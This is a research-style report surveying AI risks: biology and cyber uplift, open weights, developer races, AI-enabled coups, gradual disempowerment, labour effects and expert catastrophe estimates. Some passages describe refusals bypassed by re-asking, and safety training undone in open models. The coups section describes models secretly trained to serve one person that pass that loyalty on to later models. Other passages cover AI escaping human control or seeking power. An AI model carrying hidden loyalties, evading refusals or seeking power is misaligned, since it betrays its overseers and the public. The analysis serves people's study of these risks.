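So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at the core sequence 1.3 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.35. Even at the top of that range, more than four in five novices would have failed. This is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most beginners into competent virologists.

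This result may not hold for later models. The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, which often got important details wrong in the hardest task. Hong and colleagues point out that newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. People are also getting better at using AI. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also tested only the claim about skill. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same model might help an expert more than a novice. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles the participants did not.

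Developers judge their newer models against thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their safety policies call for stronger precautions. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

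Anthropic's caution need not conflict with the trial's result, because Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after the trial ended. But nobody outside the companies can check the current judgements against an experiment of similar quality. A new trial would take months, and the models would change again in that time.

### Fraud and disinformation

AI-assisted fraud is well documented. Inside Privacy's summary of Bengio and colleagues' report lists scams, blackmail, extortion, defamation, sexual images made without consent and images of child abuse. Fake sexual images of real people disproportionately target women and girls. These harms don't require more advanced AI, because cloned voices and faked photographs are already good enough to deceive or humiliate people.

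How much fraud will grow is uncertain, but many on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected deception to drive future cybercrime losses, through fake audio and video, automated selection of victims and personalized messages. As with break-ins, the reasoning is that AI reduces the work involved. A careful personal approach used to take a swindler hours, so most people received only crude mass emails, but AI can write a personal message to everyone.

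Experts rank political disinformation high among their worries, but there is much less evidence that AI has made it more harmful. In experiments, AI-written content changes people's beliefs, and models trained with more computing power tend to be more persuasive. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence, however, that AI content manipulates people at scale outside experiments.

The lack of evidence might mean that fears of AI propaganda are exaggerated. Getting people to read and believe propaganda was always harder than producing it, and AI helps less with the harder part. But the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because persuasion is harder to detect than fraud. Victims of fraud usually notice that their money is gone, whereas people whose opinions have shifted may never know that a machine wrote what they read.

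### Why open weights are harder to control

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some attempts still worked, but someone who keeps trying may attract attention and lose their account. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

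When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it privately. Nobody can recall the copies, and the developer cannot monitor how people use them or ban anyone. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people with the weights can often undo that training easily. One open model occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but asking again a few times got past the refusals.

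The danger depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that the strongest open model it tested, GLM-5.2, lagged closed models by four months on short hacking tasks and by almost seven months on simulated networks. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so if the gap stays at four to seven months, open models will match it between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

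Open models can also be very cheap. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. The NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Attackers could therefore still buy access to closed models if developers stopped releasing open weights.

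Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and no company can withdraw the model later. Researchers need access to the weights for some kinds of safety work. For most models these benefits probably outweigh the risk, because most models can't do much harm. The case for withholding weights is strongest for models that can break into well-defended networks or give serious help with a biological weapon, because a mistaken release could not be reversed.

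### Do the same tools help defenders more?

Software makers can use the same AI models as attackers to find flaws first. An early version of Claude Mythos reportedly helped to identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*. Attackers pay between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars for working code that exploits an unknown browser flaw, so removing flaws in bulk could deprive them of valuable tools. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in autumn 2026.

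In the long run, AI that finds software flaws could favour defenders. When a software maker fixes a flaw, every user who installs the update gets the fix. The maker can also use AI to search new code for flaws before releasing it. If AI became good enough to find nearly every serious flaw, attackers with the same AI would have little left to find.

The near future looks worse. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if its agent crashes a server, but a hospital harms itself if its defensive agent wrongly shuts down the patient records system. The hospital must therefore keep a person in charge and accept slower responses. Fixes also help only the organisations that install them, and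 many run old software that nobody maintains.

Organisations can still do a great deal to protect themselves without autonomous defences. The NCSC says that standard good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, and the British government is trying out frontier models for its own defence, as *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more will probably vary by organisation. Large software companies may become harder to break into, while schools, clinics and small firms become easier targets.

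The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. AI may speed up the design of vaccines and treatments, but a vaccine must still be tested, manufactured and delivered to each person, whereas a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. An attacker who used AI to make a weapon would have a head start that defenders with comparable abilities could not quickly overcome.

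## What could go wrong without misuse or a disobedient system?

AI could do great harm even if nobody used it to attack anyone and every system did what its owner wanted. Competing developers could release systems they had not tested enough. A small group could take over a country because it no longer needed anyone else's cooperation. Ordinary people could also lose influence slowly, as companies and governments came to depend on AI instead of on them. (A coup is deliberate, so it could also count as misuse, but the wide replacement of people by AI is what would make it easier.)

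### Why two developers might both skip their tests

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are about to release competing AI models, and each can either spend three months on safety tests or skip them. The market is worth $10 billion in profit. If both companies make the same choice, they split it equally. If only one skips the tests, it launches first and takes $8 billion. Each company that skips also creates a 10% chance of an accident that would cost Alder and Birch $10 billion each, which lowers each one's expected profit by $1 billion.

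| Expected profit | Birch tests | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests | Alder $5 billion, Birch $5 billion | Alder $1 billion, Birch $7 billion |
| Alder skips | Alder $7 billion, Birch $1 billion | Alder $3 billion, Birch $3 billion |

Whatever Birch does, Alder earns $2 billion more by skipping the tests, and the same is true for Birch. Both therefore skip them and earn $3 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Alder's managers may hate the risk and still skip the tests, because if only Alder tested, it would lose most of the market and remove only half the danger.

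If an accident would also cost the public $30 billion, and courts made the responsible company pay, skipping the tests would cost a company another $3 billion on average, enough to make both companies test. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so this liability deters small disasters better than huge ones. A $3 billion fine for either company that skipped the tests would have the same effect without waiting for an accident, provided the regulator could catch offenders.

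Verification keeps either company from skipping tests unnoticed. If each can see before launch whether the other is testing, and can respond by skipping too, neither can count on the $7 billion from skipping alone. They are then choosing between $5 billion each if both test and $3 billion each if both skip.

With slightly different numbers, trust would be enough to get both companies to test. Suppose customers avoid a company that skips its tests when its rival doesn't, so that it earns only $4 billion. Alder then does best by doing whatever it expects Birch to do. This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on such games, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes work by researchers who see the race between states as a trust dilemma, because racing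 makes war and loss of control more likely for everyone. They are right only if the states themselves believe the danger is large enough that each would rather hold back if the others do.

Several heads of American AI companies backed the idea of slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) then asked, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when two profit-seeking firms would do so without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low, and only restraint is stable if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

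Firms may prefer to race even when the risk is far too high for everyone else. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 8% a year if they race and by 4% if they keep pace with safety. If the risk is constant, Fudenberg and Koh's equations imply that both firms prefer racing as long as the chance of disaster is below about 4% a year. At 4% a year, the chance of a disaster reaches 50% after about 17 years. The firms accept this risk because, in the model, they count only their own lost profits. Verification would not help, since neither firm wants to slow down. Protecting the public would require liability or a law.

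Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms find it harder to sustain restraint when they can hide what their unreleased models can do, because a cheating firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but a race can still happen even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI itself.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 300 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half steps for more money. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their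 choices. They were more likely to develop unsafely when their rival had just done so.

If developers behave like these players, seeing a rival hold back would influence them more than a frightening estimate of the risk. But the finding about rivals comes from an exploratory analysis, done after the planned tests had found nothing. The evidence for the paper's title claim, that falling behind makes people less careful, is even weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI accident could hurt people outside the race.

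### When a leader needs fewer people

Anyone who tries to seize or keep power illegally needs help from many people, including soldiers and officials to carry out orders and workers to keep essential services running. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, but their coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, something armed robots built to obey their commander would have done.

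Spying on a population has also required many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and even more informants to watch 16 million people. AI that reads messages and recognises faces could do much of that work with a small staff. This surveillance would need no robots, so repression could become easier well before AI can replace soldiers.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, examines how AI could help one person or a small group seize power. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey the leader personally, even when the orders are illegal. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train models to serve one person, and those models could pass the loyalty on to later models they help to build. A few people could also keep the best AI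 for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had much weaker systems.

Nobody has carried out a coup in any of these ways, so the argument depends on what AI would make possible. Exclusive access looks the most plausible in the near term, because many researchers already expect companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. Secret loyalties are hard to rule out as long as developers cannot inspect a model's goals. Replacing an army is much further off, because people still build, supply and repair the weapons.

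In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index currently classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of those eight would become authoritarian and a 5% chance that at least three would. Panelists who expected higher numbers argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

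These are high probabilities for such a drastic change. The index has a "hybrid regime" category between flawed democracies and authoritarian states, and even Turkey was still in that category in the 2024 edition. For the forecast to come true, two of the eight would have to fall further than Turkey had.

It is harder to tell how much of the 25% is due to AI. When the question did not specify how fast AI would progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states to stay at about two. But an expert can expect two and still see a sizeable chance of four, so comparing the answers does not isolate AI's effect. Democracy is also already declining in several of these countries. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies* reports that American democracy is deteriorating at unprecedented speed, and lists Italy and the United Kingdom among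 the countries where decline recently began.

### Will a few actors control the most capable AI?

A small group would find it harder to dominate if many organisations could build equally capable AI. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that of about 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, 46% expected the most advanced AI to stay with a few actors in 2035 and 54% expected it to spread.

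Respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, used a slider on which one end stood for two or three actors able to build frontier systems and the other for dozens. Only 10% put it near the middle. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal think those who chose few actors expect better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, which only a few can afford, while those who chose many expect breakthroughs that make leading models smaller and cheaper.

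The small majority for diffusion depends on the oldest respondents. Only 32% of those aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Among all respondents aged 35 to 64, about 57% expected concentration, which reverses the overall result. The respondents were mostly members of the Council, 84% of those who gave a location were based in North America, and only 39% rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with AI's technical side. The survey is good evidence that foreign policy experts disagree, but the 54% majority for diffusion does little to show that AI will spread.

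They agreed more about who would gain. Three-quarters expected companies, armed groups and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and almost 70% thought AI companies and large technology firms would gain the most. Many also worried that these companies would gain power over their regulators.

Some remedies for the race could concentrate power further. Two or three developers can watch one another and agree on limits much more easily than forty can, but those two or three would hold enormous power. Of the experts surveyed, 43% thought a binding international treaty would concentrate AI capabilities. If AI were spread widely instead, more people could misuse it and more developers would be racing.

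### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and enough consent to avoid strikes and revolts. If AI takes over the work, institutions lose much of their reason to care what people want, even if elections continue.

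In the United States, income and payroll taxes supply about four-fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. Suppose AI takes over most paid work within twenty years, and the government comes to depend on taxes from a handful of AI companies. Then electricity runs short, and an official must choose between data centres and homes. The companies can threaten to move abroad, while most people can no longer threaten to strike because AI does their work. People still vote, but AI systems write most of the news they read and most of the official's briefings. Each earlier decision to automate may have been sensible, and any company that refused would have lost business to its rivals.

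Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil has less need for productive, educated citizens, and many such governments have treated their people badly. Norway is a counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Rich democracies might likewise keep serving their citizens out of habit and law, but Norway still depends on its people's work, and a fully automated country would not.

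Making every AI system obedient would not prevent this, because the companies and ministries the systems obey could themselves stop serving people.

The strongest objections concern ownership. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson points out that people would still own the capital when AI did all the work, so they would receive the income. Even if AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it and hand it out. Davidson expects great concentration of wealth, but sees no reason why the people at the top would lose power too. There would be few of them, they would have truthful AI advisers, and they could agree to avoid ruinous competition. Davidson guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, a few people ending up with nearly all power is about ten times as likely as everyone losing it.

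One reply is that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or government payments would have nothing to fall back on if the rules changed. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. This example supports a theory of gradual, unnoticed loss of power less than it seems to, though, because the monarchy lost much of its power through civil war and revolution.

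Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including many ways the process could speed itself up but none it could slow itself down, so that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People who felt threatened by a technology have organised in the past, and Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. Davidson also thinks a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for them.

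Time to respond helps only people who still have some leverage. Workers can strike against automation while employers still need them, so resistance would be most effective early, when the harm is least obvious. These objections make it unlikely that all of humanity would drift into powerlessness unnoticed. They are much weaker evidence that most people would keep their influence, and Davidson finds the argument much more convincing when a small elite stays in charge. For most people, that would be very similar to a successful coup.

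### Has AI started to cost people jobs?

Gradual disempowerment would begin with employers needing fewer people. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

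They say AI may not fully explain the drop in hiring. Interest rates rose, and companies that had hired far too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring. Both happened at about the time chatbots spread, so we can't separate the causes by timing alone. Job advertisements provide evidence more specific to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. But technology and finance, which use a lot of AI, are also sensitive to interest rates.

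In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations by how much people actually use AI for their tasks. If AI were destroying jobs, employment should have fallen most where people use it most. They found no detectable effect on employment up to 2025, but they did find a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations, mainly among the lowest earners. The employment result is evidence against large job losses before 2026, but a slowdown in hiring takes time to show up in total employment, and AI agents have improved much since then.

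RAISE US has a stake in this debate. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that it started with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, with partners including Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Its co-founder Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, warns of unemployment high enough to "destabilize our country and our democracy". A shortfall of 4.5% in one part of the workforce is far below that level, and employers still need nearly everyone they needed before.

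### Why obedient AI would not be enough

If developers learned to make AI do exactly what its owner wanted, they would remove most of the danger of active loss of control. The race would also become less dangerous, because developers would give up less by being careful. But the same discovery would help a would-be dictator, since a coup requires an army that won't disobey. Obedient AI would also replace workers at least as fast as unreliable AI, and probably faster.

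The remedies for these risks are therefore mostly political and legal. Governments could guard against a coup by requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders, letting outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and making sure no single person controls access to the most capable systems. Kulveit and colleagues propose countering gradual disempowerment by measuring how much influence people still have, keeping people in charge of critical decisions, and taxing income from AI. Such measures may be harder to get right than technical ones. Saeri and colleagues' panel expected power centralisation and unemployment to remain serious risks even with sensible mitigation.

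Governments could give cash to people who lose their jobs, but this would protect their income without restoring their bargaining power. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, wants governments to aim for full employment instead, according to Irwin and Brown. He would use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. That would work as long as people do those jobs better than machines, or other people prefer a human to do them.

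## How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Published estimates run from below 1% to 75%, depending on who answers, what counts as a catastrophe and what the question assumes. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10% for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In 2026, the median expert on another panel gave AI a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if it progresses slowly, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. These estimates are good evidence that many experts take the danger seriously, but not a reliable measure of how large it is.

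| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Condition | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | None | None | 10% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | None | 5% |
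| AI researchers | October 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | None | HLMI exists | 5% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | None | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | None | 25% |
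| Panel of AI experts | May to June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | 2% |
| Panel of AI experts | May to June 2026 | The same | 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | 10% |
| Panel of AI experts | May to June 2026 | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | None | 62% |
| National security practitioners | April to July 2026 | AI kills at least 10 million people | 2050 | None | Below 5% |

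Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. The two tournament rows are among the few that differ only in who answered.

### The survey of 2,778 researchers

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal to take a survey. The invitation offered them $50, described the subject as the future of AI progress, and did not mention risk. About 15% took part.

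Nearly all of them answered two questions about very bad outcomes. For one, they assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. The other question had three wordings, shown in the first three rows of the table, and each person received one at random.

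Across these four questions, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The median estimate of the risk of extinction was 10% when the question was about losing control of AI, but 5% when it was about AI in general. This seems contradictory, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be likelier than all the ways combined. However, different people answered the two questions, and their views were closer than the medians suggest. Of those asked about control, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 47% of those asked about AI in general, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Because people answer in round numbers,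 a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. A reported "doubling" of risk between two surveys could likewise reflect only a small difference in opinion.

Concern fell slightly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance dropped from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate dropped from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. Over the same year, researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner, so shorter timelines did not coincide with greater concern in this group.

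Other surveys from the period found similar or lower figures. In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2%. Of 327 computational linguists surveyed in 2022, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

The 2023 answers are dated, because researchers gave them before AI agents could do a day's programming or break into a hardened network. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. Grace still described them as "coming soon" in *FAQ*, a set of replies to critics written after the paper on the 2023 survey came out in October 2025.

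### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, within some five-year period. The experts gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress, the same scenarios as in the panel's cybercrime forecasts. In 2030, AI is still an assistant in the slow scenario and at least matches the best people in the rapid one.

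| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel estimated how likely a catastrophe is in worlds where AI develops quickly and in worlds where it develops slowly. These worlds may differ in more than speed, so the estimates don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. Similarly, towns with flood barriers may flood more often than towns without them, because people build barriers beside dangerous rivers. Learning that a town has a barrier could therefore reasonably raise someone's estimate of its flood risk, even though the barrier reduces that risk.

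In the same way, a forecaster told that AI progressed rapidly up to 2030 can infer that governments probably did not restrict AI much, that companies probably raced, and that better algorithms may have been easy to find. If the algorithms were easy to find, a law that slowed the leading companies might leave much of the danger in place, because others could find them too. But a slowdown could achieve more than the forecasts imply if developers used the time well. The scenarios also describe different levels of ability in 2030, so some of the gap may reflect how capable AI is rather than how quickly it got there.

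Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters wrote that faster progress leaves society and governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Their explanations support a causal link between speed and risk, but the fivefold ratio doesn't measure its strength.

The overall risk also depends on how likely each scenario is. If rapid progress had a 30% chance and slow progress the other 70%, the overall risk by 2100 would be about 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. Someone who thought rapid progress was nearly certain would get almost 10% from the same forecasts.

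The chance of catastrophe can depend as much on policy as on the speed of development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) builds a mathematical model around two judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if developers go at full speed, taking 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats the top experts. It lowers that to 40% under a regime that requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. In the model, risk accumulates over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). The two probabilities correspond to hazards of 1.39 and 0.51, so the regime removes about 63% of the hazard. These figures rest on one group's judgements, and the arithmetic adds no evidence for them. But they show why someone's "chance of doom" means little unless they also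 say what they expect governments to do.

### A much smaller disaster is likelier than not

The panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. A single plane crash caused by AI could qualify. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

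Experts estimate that if the event happens at all, it has a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the first figure by their median probability that it ever happens gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. That is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study, in which specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone at 21% by 2030, even though the study used a much higher threshold for deaths and the same threshold for financial damage.

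Some of the gap comes from the Delphi definition, which also covers intangible harm, and from the use of a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. Even so, at least one of these expert panels seems likely to be badly wrong, and they disagree about events only a few years away.

The panel's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15% if AI progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Forecasters who gave the highest shares argued that AI is becoming so entangled with everything else that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe that doesn't involve it. On that view, a pandemic or a nuclear war could also count as an AI catastrophe, which would raise the share attributed to AI without raising the total risk.

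### Safety leaders and security officials

People who work on these dangers give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more.

Few people choose this career if they think the risk is tiny, so we would expect a high median from this group even if the true risk were low. The invitations also drew heavily on one part of the field. The estimates could still be right, since these people have thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone. But a survey of them cannot show how much their answers reflect what they know and how much they reflect who enters the field and who was invited.

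The respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not consider humanity disempowered if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence. The question did not mention AI as the cause, so the answers may include some risk from nuclear war or engineered disease.

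For the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), researchers questioned 111 national security practitioners, including retired generals and former senior officials. IST reports that 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050. The other 60% must have given a lower figure or no figure, so the median was probably below 5%. For comparison, the World Health Organization estimates that there were about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic.

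A third of the respondents expected that within ten years AI would operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that, at the launch, the survey's lead author called respondents "very confident" of this. The published figure of 33% does not support that description.

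Of the respondents, 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. This may be the most useful result for policy, and it does not depend on respondents agreeing about the probability. An official who estimates 2% and accepts at most 1% falls in this group, as does one who estimates 30% and accepts at most 10%.

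### What individual researchers say

Individual estimates get more attention than surveys and are often higher. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Because these phrases contain no number, one reader could take "meaningful" to mean 3% and another 40%.

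Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, calling that "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, said that many people in the industry privately fear that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Common Dreams. Coxon's remark is a second-hand account of their fears and doesn't estimate a probability.

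In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) reports two estimates much higher than Nanda's. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, without a stated deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Someone could hold Williams' view and still expect humanity to survive if they expected governments to step in.

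These statements show that some experienced people inside the leading companies are seriously worried, but they are weak evidence of how common that worry is. Nanda's estimate comes from videos collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, for a project in which worried researchers address the public. A researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% has no reason to record a video, and few journalists would report that estimate. The participants said their concern was sincere and not marketing. That is believable, particularly from people who criticise their own employers, but it doesn't show that their estimates are accurate.

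### How many researchers want to slow down?

Support for slowing AI may have grown since 2023. Sandle reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% preferred the current speed, and 39% wanted faster progress, including 16% who wanted it much faster.

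The two results are only loosely comparable. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general and offered no option to stop, while the new one was about the most advanced systems. Progress was also slower in 2023, so a researcher who was content with the speed then might want to slow down now without having changed their views. The November result also measures policy preferences, not estimates of risk. A researcher might want a slowdown even if they put the risk of extinction at 1%, or put it at 20% and oppose a slowdown because they expect less careful developers to take the lead.

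### Who answers, and does it matter?

The best-known objection to the AI Impacts survey comes from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich argues that many of the questions are written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents must assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and wants funders to pay for proper studies of each risk.

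The survey's data largely undercut the complaint about the HLMI assumption. Only one of the four questions about the worst outcomes contained that assumption, and people who answered the others gave similar or higher figures. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey mentioned extinction without a mechanism. One wording did name a vague mechanism, human inability to control AI, and the people who saw it gave the highest figures. But a separate question gives the critics some support. It covered eleven possible traits of AI systems in 2043, including several linked to risk, and the only one the median researcher thought less likely than not was that some systems would "take actions to attain power".

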